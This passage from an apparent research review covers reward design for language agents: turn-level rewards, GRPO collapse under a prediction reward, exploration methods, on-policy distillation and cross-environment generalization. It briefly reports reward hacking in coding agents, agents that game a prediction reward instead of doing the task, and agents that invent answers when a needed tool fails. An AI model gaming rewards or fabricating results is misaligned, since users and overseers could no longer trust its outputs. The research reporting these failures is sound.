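Designers can also reward the agent for what it does in each turn. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues tried this on airline tasks from Tau-Bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (April 2026). Each task comes with a list of reference actions that solve it. The researchers gave 1 point for a tool call that exactly matched one of these actions, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for any other change to the database. They subtracted 0.1 points for an error and 0.2 for a repeated call.

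These values look sensible, but the agent trained on them did worse than before training. The table shows the success rates of a model with 30 billion parameters on 50 new airline tasks, with four trials each:

| Training | Updates | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.0% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 480 | 54.0% |
| Turn-by-turn GRPO, outcome reward | 60 | 68.0% |
| Turn-by-turn GRPO, intuitive turn rewards | 187 | 54.0% |
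| Calibrated turn rewards | not stated | 69.5% |

Modecrua and colleagues trace part of the problem to the way turn-by-turn GRPO combines its rewards. It normalizes the rewards at each turn across the group, adds up these values from the current turn onward, and then adds the normalized outcome:

advantage of a turn = sum of normalized turn rewards from that turn on + normalized outcome

The outcome can reverse the sign. These are the average advantages for different kinds of turn:

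| Kind of turn | From turn rewards alone | With the outcome added |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | +1.22 | +1.22 |
| Partial match | +0.11 | −0.11 |
| Looking something up | +0.05 | −0.65 |
| Other change to the database | +0.03 | −1.45 |

In a typical failed attempt, the outcome adds about −0.87. Modecrua and colleagues had given 0.3 points for lookups to encourage them, but training discouraged them. They call this a misaligned advantage. They accept the reversal for other database changes, because 98.5% of these occurred in failed attempts and should be discouraged.

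The researchers set the reward for each kind of turn according to how strongly it was associated with success. Lookups were about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so they cut the reward for lookups from 0.3 to 0. They lowered the reward for other database changes from 0.1 to −0.1. They also gave the outcome less weight and discounted later rewards. They then checked the signs of the advantages and adjusted again. Two or three rounds were enough.

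Modecrua and colleagues attribute only part of the drop from 68% to 54% to dense rewards. They attribute about 70% of this 14-point gap to the learning rate, which was three times as high in the run with the outcome reward, 25% to dense rewards spreading the update over turns that don't affect success, and 5% to misaligned advantages. They don't explain how they arrived at these shares. If the shares are correct, misalignment accounted for less than one point. Plain GRPO with an outcome reward also scored 54%, so using a sparse reward didn't guarantee success either.

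The improvement from 68% to 69.5% is just as uncertain, since it amounts to 3 more successes in 200 trials. A closer comparison comes from a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, which after 60 updates at the same learning rate scored 64.6% with the outcome reward and 62.0% with calibrated turn rewards. Other calibrated runs reached 66.7% and 68.0%, but with different settings and much longer training. Calibration probably repairs badly chosen turn rewards, which had lowered this model's score to 57.3%, but the results don't establish that calibration beats a well-tuned outcome reward.

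### Paying an agent to predict

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, July 2026) makes a stronger case against one kind of dense reward. Wang trained 74 versions of language agents and registered predictions about the results before the runs finished. Most of the agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating food and putting it away, where success earns 10 points and failure 0.

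At each step, the agent also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared the prediction with what happened and gave it an accuracy score Φ from 0 to 1. The agent then received the change in this score, multiplied by a coefficient λ of 0.1:

extra reward = λ·(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1})

The extra rewards cancel as they do in potential-based shaping, so they can add at most 0.1 points to an episode. That method's guarantee doesn't apply here, because Φ depends on the agent's predictions as well as the state. Still, 0.1 points seems harmless next to 10 points for success.

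With a 4-billion-parameter model, success fell to about 1% while the agent's predictions became perfect, because it had learned to spend all 50 steps of an episode in situations where it knew what it would see next. The title refers to an old puzzle about theories that describe the brain as minimizing surprise: why don't people go into a dark room and stay there?

The cause is the division by the standard deviation in GRPO. Suppose four attempts at a task all fail, with total shaping scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. With λ = 0.1, their rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06. The mean is 0.04 and the standard deviation of the four rewards is 0.0141. Ignoring the stabilizing constant ε, the advantages are

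- (0.02 − 0.04) / 0.0141 = −1.41
- (0.04 − 0.04) / 0.0141 = 0, for both middle attempts
- (0.06 − 0.04) / 0.0141 = 1.41

With λ = 0.01, the differences from the mean are ten times smaller, but so is the standard deviation, and the advantages stay the same. In general, λ cancels:

A_i = (λ·s_i − λ·mean(s)) / (λ·std(s)) = (s_i − mean(s)) / std(s)

where s_i is the shaping score of attempt i. Any coefficient above zero gives the same result, until it is so small that ε matters. (In Wang's experiments, ε was one millionth.)

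In a group with one success and three failures, the success gets an advantage of 1.73. A trivial difference between two failures therefore has almost as much influence on the policy as the difference between success and failure. Without division by the group's standard deviation, the four failed attempts would have advantages between −0.02 and 0.02 at λ = 0.1, while a single success worth 10 points would have an advantage of 7.5.

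Wang's training program normalized the rewards of all the individual steps in a group, up to about 200, rather than four totals. The coefficient λ still cancels, but the largest advantages can be bigger. They reached 5 to 9 in groups where every attempt failed, compared with about 0.1 without the division. Reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 barely changed these advantages, and the agents still collapsed.

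The collapse reinforces itself because when every attempt in a group fails, the update pushes the model toward predictable behavior. Success then becomes rarer, so more groups fail entirely.

### What prevented the collapse

Wang then removed one part of this mechanism at a time. These are the success rates of the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over the last six checks during training:

| Training | Success |
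|---|---|
| GRPO without the prediction reward | 49.5% |
| GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups of failures left out | 39.6% |
| Prediction reward, withdrawn early in training | 40.1% |

Agents trained without the division from the start performed normally, but one that had already collapsed stayed at zero when Wang switched off the division and continued training. Even when the prediction reward did no harm, agents without it did about as well.

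Other experiments support this explanation. The same reward also ruined agents in WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and leaving out the division again prevented this. Training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation of a small group, including PPO, didn't collapse with the prediction reward either. When Wang replaced the prediction score with equally variable random numbers that the agent couldn't influence, success fell to 23% but didn't collapse completely. Apparently, the amplified reward causes a complete collapse only if the agent can act to increase it.

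Wang also used the correct predictions as ordinary training examples, without any reward. This raised the average success rate in a final test of 140 games from 44% to 60%. But training on shuffled predictions or random words helped at least as much, so the gain evidently didn't come from the agents knowing their world better. With an 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs trained on the correct predictions collapsed.

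The study has clear limits. Wang worked alone, used models from a single family with at most 8 billion parameters, ran most variants only once, and tested one kind of prediction reward. Some of the registered predictions also failed. For example, Wang had expected the largest model to last longest, but it collapsed before the 4-billion-parameter one.

But the algebra doesn't depend on model size, and a separate study, *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026), found the same effect in mathematics. Yu gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted up to 0.3 points for length, so when every answer in a group is wrong, the shortest gets the highest advantage. With the division, a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from about 72% on grade-school problems to an average of 8% over four runs, as its answers shrank to a few tokens. Without the division, it stayed at 72%. On harder problems,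 a model with 7 billion parameters fell to zero with the division and rose from 51% to 68% without it, though Yu ran each version only once.

Not every extra reward had this effect. When Yu favored longer wrong answers, or wrong answers in the right format, the models didn't collapse within the 40 updates of training. A model can still solve a problem when it writes more, but not when it writes only one token. The risk of collapse also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. The larger model already solved 91% of the grade-school problems, and at most one group in 32 consisted entirely of wrong answers, so there were few groups in which the extra reward could be amplified. Designers usually add extra rewards for hard tasks, where all-wrong groups are common.

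In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, partial credit had its effect through the same kind of groups of failed attempts that caused the collapse here. But the two rewards measured different things. An attempt that gets more of the database right is closer to success, while an agent can predict its observations perfectly without doing anything useful.

### Mixed results elsewhere

Results from other tasks also depend on what the extra reward measures. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained agents to decide which medical information to request and when to stop. In diagnosis, adding a reward for questions that reduced uncertainty worked better than an outcome reward alone in all three runs. It also avoided a failure on high-risk cases that occurred when training with only the outcome reward. But the best amount of added reward varied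 by task.

For coding agents, *FLARE* (2026) reports that step scores from a language model improved results on four benchmarks over a pass-or-fail reward alone. The method combines the step scores into one advantage for the whole attempt, so it doesn't concentrate credit on single steps, a practice that hurt performance in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues.

The opposite happened in *ACE-SQL* (2026), a system that turns questions into database queries. Its retriever selects the columns each query needs. Rewarding only exactly correct selections improved the retriever by 2.7 points, while partial credit improved it by only 0.8 and made the full system 1.5 points worse than before this training. A query that lacks one necessary column may be useless, and the researchers suspect that partial credit favored selections that looked reasonable but had such a gap.

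Partial credit doesn't reliably prevent cheating. In a November 2026 coding study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda found that partial credit for passed tests did not significantly change reward hacking.

### Dense rewards to explore, outcomes to learn

If a dense reward helps an agent find solutions but is a poor definition of success, a designer can use it only for exploration. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RSPO*, published such a method in July 2026. Training repeats these steps:

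1. Make a copy of the agent and train it for three updates on a dense reward.
2. Let the copy attempt tasks. Replace the dense rewards in the resulting records with the actual outcomes, and store the records.
3. Train the main agent for three updates on outcomes alone. In each update, seven eighths of the data come from its own new attempts and one eighth from the store, with a preference for successful attempts.

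The dense reward affects which attempts the main agent receives, but never how those attempts are scored. A mistake in the dense reward can therefore waste attempts without making failure look like success. The method resembles hindsight relabeling, which also changes the rewards in stored experience, but it keeps the goal the same.

The dense reward came from another language model, which Liu and colleagues trained to score each step so that the scores in an attempt added up to its result. No person had to decide what counted as progress, but the researchers needed a collection of scored attempts to train the model.

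These are the success rates with and without the method for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over three runs. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that also compares individual steps:

| Algorithm | ALFWorld, without → with | WebShop, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 69.0% → 74.7% | 65.1% → 70.6% |
| GiGPO | 88.8% → 90.4% | 67.4% → 75.3% |
| PPO | 68.0% → 76.6% | 57.3% → 69.3% |

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were mostly smaller, averaging 2.4 points in ALFWorld and 4.0 in WebShop. Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger model already finds a wide enough range of solutions. Several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but all twelve comparisons showed a gain.

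Training the copy takes extra computation, which could explain part of the benefit. To check this, the researchers trained the copy on outcomes instead of dense rewards and left everything else the same. Success in WebShop was then 64.1%, about the same as plain GRPO, so the dense reward did contribute to the benefit. When they trained an agent on the dense reward alone, its success rate rose at first and then fell, although the dense reward kept rising. In the full method, the copy gets only three updates at a time, which probably gives it little chance to exploit the reward.

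The method also made the agent's experience more varied. Liu and colleagues counted repeated states in a fixed window late in training and found 1,167 with plain GRPO and 623 with their method. The tasks were the same in both cases, so better exploration can lead an agent to more varied states without any change to the environment.

The order of rewards differs from the sparse-to-dense schedule of Park and colleagues. But their agents started untrained, while a pretrained model already has strong habits that a dense reward may help it break.

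### A teacher for every token

On-policy distillation gives a language model feedback on every token without a designer having to define progress. A stronger model, the teacher, judges the text that the student writes. As *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) describes it, the student first attempts a task. The teacher then reads the same text and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The signal for a token is

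signal = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the signal is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −1.61 and the token becomes less likely. A failed attempt provides as much feedback as a successful one, so the student can still learn when every attempt in a group fails.

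In ordinary distillation, the student copies text that the teacher wrote. It sees only situations that the teacher reached, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback on the situations that the student reaches. This addresses a lack of state variability as well as a lack of reward, but only within the tasks that the designer supplies.

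*Dense Is Not Enough* (2026), which studies agents that take many turns, argues that the standard method of giving feedback on every token should not weight all tokens equally. Some tokens matter more for the rest of the task, and some corrections are beyond what the student model can currently learn. For example, an agent's choice of which file to open can decide whether it succeeds, while the wording of a polite phrase hardly matters.

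The standard method also corrects confident mistakes too weakly, as Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, found in November 2026. The reason lies in how a network turns its internal scores into probabilities. If the student gave a token the probability p, the update changes that token's score in proportion to the signal times (1 − p). Suppose the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.1:

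| Student's probability | Signal | Signal × (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1.61 | −0.80 |
| 0.90 | −2.20 | −0.22 |
| 0.99 | −2.29 | −0.02 |

In the last row, the student disagrees most with the teacher but receives the smallest correction. Cao and colleagues instead train the student to match the teacher's probability for the token directly. In their tests on fixed sets of attempts, this restored much of the missing correction for confident tokens.

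The teacher also limits what the student can learn. Its feedback is useful only if it performs well in the student's situation, which it may never have reached itself. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, points out that a designer who trains a student on finished solutions can first remove the wrong ones. In on-policy distillation, the student learns from everything the teacher would do, including its mistakes. An outcome reward gives far less information per attempt, but it can reward a solution that no teacher would have found.

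## 2025 to 2026: language agents that fail outside their training environment

### Why agents practice in so few worlds

A better reward or a better teacher can improve an agent only on the tasks it practices. Language agents mostly practice in a few fairly uniform environments, because varied ones are expensive to build and hard to get right.

Training takes far more attempts than the owner of a real website would allow. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained agents on 3,930 tasks from WebShop, the simulated shopping site. With eight attempts per task and up to ten actions per attempt, one pass through the tasks can take 314,400 actions. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) points out that some actions on a real site, such as deleting an item, are irreversible, and that most environments have no reliable way to reset.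 Some owners also keep agents out. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity over its shopping agent.

Developers therefore train agents on copies. In early 2026, Barber and Denain published a survey of this market with the research institute Epoch AI, based on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that sell environments. They give these rough prices:

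| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| One task with an automatic check | $200 to $2,000 |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| A high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

These are informal estimates, some of them from sellers, and the Slack figure comes from a single interviewee. They put the cost of another task in an existing copy at a couple of thousand dollars at most, and the cost of another website at $20,000 before anyone has written a task for it. A single copy may support hundreds of tasks. Developers on a budget will therefore tend to add new content to an existing environment, which is the kind of variation that He and colleagues found least helpful. Coding is a partial exception, because setting up another repository is cheap enough that many coding environments contain only one task.

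The largest laboratories can afford more varied training environments. According to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to train its ChatGPT agent. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year.

Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hardest part was keeping quality high while producing more tasks. Someone has to confirm that each task is possible and that a model can't cheat the automatic check. One researcher complained that many website copies are too buggy to be useful. Outsiders can imitate a commercial product's screens, but its owner knows the unusual cases best.

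A task's difficulty must also suit the model, because GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same result. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a success rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, while a group of eight has only a 15% chance. Hard tasks therefore need many more attempts, which again favors simulators that need little compute.

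All this has led developers toward tasks that a program can check easily. Mathematics and coding tasks came first and remain the most plentiful. Public collections often cover only a small part of what an agent might do. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) notes that tasks solvable with only a search tool or a code interpreter produce very similar tool environments.

### What pretraining changes

A language model has broad skills from pretraining that it could lose during reinforcement learning, unlike an agent that learns an Atari game from scratch and has no skill in other games. Before any reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model that Xi and colleagues used scored 67% in one of their environments and between 27% and 34% in the other four.

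The generalization gap doesn't show whether training made an agent worse in a new environment, so the agent also needs to be compared with the untrained model there. An agent may score 90 in its training environment and 35 in a new one, a gap of 55 points. If the untrained model also scored 35 in the new environment, the training failed to transfer but did no harm. If the untrained model scored 50, the training eroded a skill that the model already had.

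### Training in one environment, testing in five

Xi and colleagues made this second comparison. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one environment at a time, then tested each agent in all five. Besides WebShop and the household simulator ALFWorld, the environments were SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine; TextCraft, where it crafts items from Minecraft; and BabyAI, where it follows instructions in a grid world. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over eight attempts per task:

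| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

The agents gained about 41 points on average in the environment where they trained, but only 3.4 points in the others. Training in ALFWorld, for instance, raised the score there from 26.6 to 92.0 and the scores elsewhere by an average of 3.1 points.

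The largest gain in a new environment was in WebShop, where training in SearchQA raised the model's score by 18.5 points. Before training, the model tended to paste a shopper's entire request into the search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. A plausible explanation for the gain is that SearchQA taught it to pick out the important details and write short queries. Not every training environment taught this skill. In an example from Xi and colleagues, an agent trained in ALFWorld repeated nearly the same search in SearchQA until it failed.

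Training on BabyAI cut the agent's score in the shopping environment WebShop from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI is the only one of the five environments that lists the available actions at every step. Xi and colleagues argue that the agent came to depend on this list and couldn't choose valid actions without it.

That may be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain all the results. TextCraft and ALFWorld don't provide a list either, and the same agent did slightly better in both than before training. With the 3-billion-parameter model, BabyAI training raised the WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4 but lowered the ALFWorld score from 13.2 to 4.5. So BabyAI training eroded a different skill in each model. Averaging eight attempts per task makes the test scores more reliable, but it doesn't show how much the results would differ with another training run.

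Training in a second environment could also lower an agent's score in environments it hadn't trained in. The larger model scored 72.9 in BabyAI after training in ALFWorld alone and 79.2 after training in WebShop alone, both better than the untrained model. But after training in ALFWorld and then WebShop, it scored 49.7. Agents mostly kept what they had learned in their first training environment, though. When one trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3.

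### Why five environments can't isolate reward density

Xi and colleagues describe the rewards in two of the five environments, WebShop and BabyAI, as dense, while the other three reward only success. "Dense" appears to mean partial credit here, since the study describes a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each attempt. If so, rewards are temporally sparse in all five environments, which differ in whether they reward partial success.

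It's tempting to blame BabyAI's poor transfer on its dense reward, but WebShop also has one, and training there helped elsewhere. These are the average changes in the four environments where an agent hadn't trained:

| Reward in the training environment | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Dense (WebShop, BabyAI) | +3.8 | +0.8 |
| Success only (SearchQA, TextCraft, ALFWorld) | +3.0 | +5.2 |

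Dense rewards do slightly better than sparse ones with the smaller model and worse with the larger one. Even a consistent difference would be hard to interpret, because the two environments with dense rewards are also the two that check actions leniently. Only BabyAI lists the available actions, and the number of training tasks ranges from 444 in TextCraft to 4,000 in SearchQA. With only five environments and this many differences, comparing averages cannot show the effect of reward density. A proper test would train agents in the same environment with two reward functions and then compare them in other environments. *Coverage, Not Targeting* used a similar design for customer service, but its test tasks came from the same benchmark as its training tasks.

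### Good transfer from easy tasks to hard ones

The same study contains strong evidence that agents do learn more than the tasks they practice. Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard ones according to how often the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved them. They then trained agents on one half and tested them on both. These are the larger model's scores on hard tasks:

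| Environment | No training | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on only easy tasks produced 64% to 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. An agent that had memorized solutions, as the maze agents trained on ten levels did, would not show this pattern.

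The hard tasks use the same tools, rules and form of observation as the easy ones, so they differ only in content, in He and colleagues' terms. Much of what the agents learned was probably which commands their environment accepts, what its replies mean and how to finish quickly. In BabyAI, training on easy tasks cut the smaller model's average attempt from 10.8 turns to 4.2. This knowledge helps with every BabyAI task but is mostly useless in a shopping environment.

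### Changing one thing at a time

Moving an agent from a grid world to a shop changes almost everything at once. In a July 2026 study of a problem they call OpenAgent, Lv, Wu and colleagues examined smaller changes. They built a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing. One finds a place's coordinates from its name, for example, and another calculates the distance between two points. They replaced the real names and telephone numbers with random ones so that a model couldn't answer from memory.

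They trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in two ways on 6,050 examples:

- In imitation learning, the model learned to reproduce demonstrations in which each tool call worked.
- In reinforcement learning, it used GRPO and received a reward at the end, with 80% for a correct answer and 20% for the right format.

They then tested both agents on 880 new tasks, first in the original sandbox and then with one aspect changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the end of training. Where the researchers altered several tools separately, it gives the average:

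| Change | No training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 82.3 | 91.4 |
| Tools return results in another format | 29.3 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| Random codes replace tool names | 22.4 | 65.2 | 86.0 |
| A familiar name now belongs to a different tool | 20.8 | 49.8 | 68.7 |
| A tool returns nothing | 19.8 | 55.2 | 62.5 |
| A tool fails and names a replacement | 23.1 | 57.3 | 89.1 |
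| The rule for ticket discounts changes | 29.2 | 72.7 | 92.4 |
| The order in which tools depend on each other is reversed | 20.2 | 39.7 | 43.6 |
| Medical facilities replace ordinary places | 26.8 | 59.2 | 87.8 |
| The request contains irrelevant chatter | 14.0 | 75.2 | 61.0 |

The agent trained by reinforcement learning handled most superficial changes. It read the new discount rule correctly and switched to a replacement tool when an error message named one. Each tool in the medical test corresponds exactly to one of the original tools, so the agent only had to recognize a familiar structure under new names.

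When the structure itself changed, its score fell by more than half. In the original sandbox, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a telephone number, and a telephone number back to a name. The researchers reversed this order and documented the change, but both agents often acted as if the old order still applied.

Irrelevant chatter lowered the reinforcement learning agent's score by 30 points and the imitation agent's by only 7, which left the imitation agent ahead. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generally adapts better, which is fair for changes to the tools but not for changes to the way a user writes.

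The reward was sparse, so this kind of brittleness doesn't require frequent rewards. But Lv and colleagues didn't vary reward density, and a denser reward might have made the agent either more or less robust.

### Symbolic anchoring

Lv and colleagues use the term symbolic anchoring for choosing a tool by its memorized name instead of its description. To test for it, they took a tool that calculated adult ticket prices, kept its name, and changed its description so that it covered only service fees. A new tool with a different name calculated the ticket prices. The model called the old tool at a rate of 1.6% before training, 23.4% after imitation learning, and 4.8% after reinforcement learning.

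The demonstrations always paired the same name with the same job, so an agent could imitate them perfectly by using the name as a shortcut and ignoring the description. The agent trained by reinforcement learning saw the same names, but it also made mistakes during training and received basic error codes when a call failed. Lv and colleagues think this encouraged it to read descriptions and replies more carefully.

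*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding about imitation. The researchers changed only the names of actions in 16 environments and kept the descriptions. AgentLM-14b, a model trained on recordings of successful agents, scored 61.2 in WebShop with the original names, 4.4 with synonyms and 3.1 with meaningless symbols. Models without such training mostly kept stable scores, so the new names didn't usually make the tasks harder. Exceptions included OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, whose WebShop score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 with meaningless symbols.

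Gu and colleagues also tested models before and after imitation learning and found that training can erode existing abilities. On ALFWorld, training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 50.5 to 55 with the original names, but lowered it from 49 to 44 with synonyms and from 45 to 36 with symbols. In a maze task, the same model's score fell from 100 to 32 even with the original names, possibly because the demonstrations were worse than what it could already do.

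In the OpenAgent sandbox, both agents ended training more accurate than the untrained model in every test in the table. Partway through training, however, the imitation agent scored between 13% and 17% when the order of the tools was reversed, compared with 20% for the untrained model. Imitation learning also made the agent permanently slower to adapt when an error message told it to use a different value. Lv and colleagues gave a score of 1 if the agent adapted at once, falling toward 0 as it repeated the failed call. The untrained model scored between 0.65 and 1.00, depending on the tool. After imitation learning, the scores were between 0 and 0.04, while the agent trained by reinforcement learning scored at least 0.86.

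### Boundary blindness

An agent should say so when a task has no solution. In one test, an essential tool failed and no other tool could replace it. The untrained model refused to answer in 12.2% of such cases. After imitation learning, it refused in 0.2% and usually invented an answer as though the tool had worked.

The agent trained by reinforcement learning also refused too rarely, but it usually noticed the error before making up an answer. In one case, it acknowledged that the distance tool was unavailable and then proposed to "assume the distance is approximately 10000 meters". Lv and colleagues use the term "boundary blindness" for this failure to recognize when a task is impossible.

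The reward makes this behavior easy to understand. Suppose a guess has a probability p of being correct. In the right format, it earns an average of

0.8·p + 0.2

A refusal in the same format earns at most 0.2, because every training task had a correct answer other than refusal. A guess is therefore at least as good as a refusal, however small p is. Rewarding correct tool calls more frequently wouldn't change this comparison. Changing it would require including impossible tasks in training and rewarding the agent for recognizing them.

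Lv and colleagues checked whether their sandbox had caused these failures. They replaced the distance tool with a real service that calculates driving distances, retrained both agents and found the same general pattern. Still, the evidence comes from one fairly small model and one narrow set of tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), a study from Meta, examined more broadly which properties of an environment help agents in new domains.

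### Learning from a single example

Although narrow training can be limiting, a model can learn surprisingly well from one problem. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on a single problem, rewarding correct answers. Its score on MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

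Almost every problem that Wang and colleagues tried raised the score by at least 30 points. The exceptions were problems that the model rarely solved, so it seldom earned a reward. One effective problem asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The last step is to take the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.7, but the answer key says 12.8. Before training, the model completed all the earlier steps most of the time and gave 12.7 in 58% of its attempts.

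Each training batch contained 128 copies of the chosen problem, and the model attempted each copy eight times, for 1,024 attempts per step. Within 100 steps, the model was solving the problem nearly every time, yet its scores on other problems kept rising. After about 1,400 steps on the sail problem, its reasoning there became a jumble of several languages with the correct calculation mixed in. This overfitting was unusual because the model's answers to test problems remained readable and accurate.

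Most likely, the model already had most of the necessary skills, and training made it use them more reliably. Part of the gain came from writing answers in the expected format, as did part of the gain from training on the full set. Wang and colleagues also tried training with no reward, using only a term that favors varied output. This raised the MATH500 score by 27.4 points, almost three quarters of the gain from training on the single example.

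An untrained network in a maze has no such skills, which helps explain why ten levels were too few for the agents in the earlier maze experiments. The mathematics model also had an easier test, because in both training and testing it only had to read a question and write an answer, without learning to use tools or interpreting replies. Its result is therefore more like transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment than transfer from BabyAI to WebShop.

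There was some transfer beyond mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, training on the best single example raised the score from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on the 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. Training on a different set of 7,500 mathematics problems raised it to 51.6%. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that a well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several fields worked better still. But these are all reasoning tests. One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities.

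## 2026: widening the environments of language agents

### Which training environments preserve other skills

Training in one environment can erode skills that an agent needs in others, as happened to some of Xi and colleagues' agents. In January 2026, researchers at Meta published *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a study of which properties of the training environment predict how much an agent loses. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in one environment at a time and tested it in the others. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box across a grid without getting it stuck, and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where it carries out experiments.

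The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had little skill there to lose. The researchers therefore prepared two starting versions. The first had a short round of reinforcement learning in WebShop. The second learned from recorded attempts in WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. These are the second version's success rates in percent, before and after 150 steps of further training:

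| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

All four agents got worse in every environment where they hadn't trained, but some lost more than others. The researchers link the size of the loss to two properties. State information richness is how much the agent has to read at each step, which they measure in characters. Planning complexity is how hard it is to make a long plan. They measure it by the average length of an attempt, counting each failed attempt as the maximum of 50 steps.

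| Trained in | Characters per state | Average attempt length | Average loss elsewhere (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

Training in the two environments with high values in both columns did the least damage. Realism didn't seem to matter, since agents trained in Sokoban, an abstract box puzzle, lost less than those trained in ALFWorld, a simulated household. To check whether the ALFWorld agents lost more simply because they had changed more, the researchers trained Sokoban agents for twice as long, until they had gained about 68 points. These agents still ranked above those trained in ALFWorld and WebShop.

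Four environments are few for a correlation, and the researchers call their evidence "indicative rather than conclusive". Both measures are also rough. Sokoban's states are long partly because the researchers wrote out the coordinates of every wall after the model failed to learn from the usual grid of symbols. Attempt length mostly reflects how often the model fails. If the model succeeded about as often as in the first row of the success table, its successful attempts took around 7 steps in Sokoban and 14 in ALFWorld, so Sokoban needed shorter plans even though it is supposedly more complex.

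### Adding irrelevant text

The researchers then tested richness directly by adding irrelevant text to what the agent reads. In ALFWorld, for example, the agent might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor in the room shows a page from a shopping site. The task, the actions and the reward stay the same. They added text to a random half of the training attempts, because too much of it made the tasks hard to learn. These are the success rates in other environments, without and with the extra text:

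| Starting version | Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | ALFWorld | – | 15.2 → 23.8 | 14.0 → 11.2 | – |
| First | WebShop | 10.8 → 17.8 | – | 12.8 → 11.0 | – |
| First | Sokoban | 20.5 → 21.2 | 15.0 → 24.8 | – | – |
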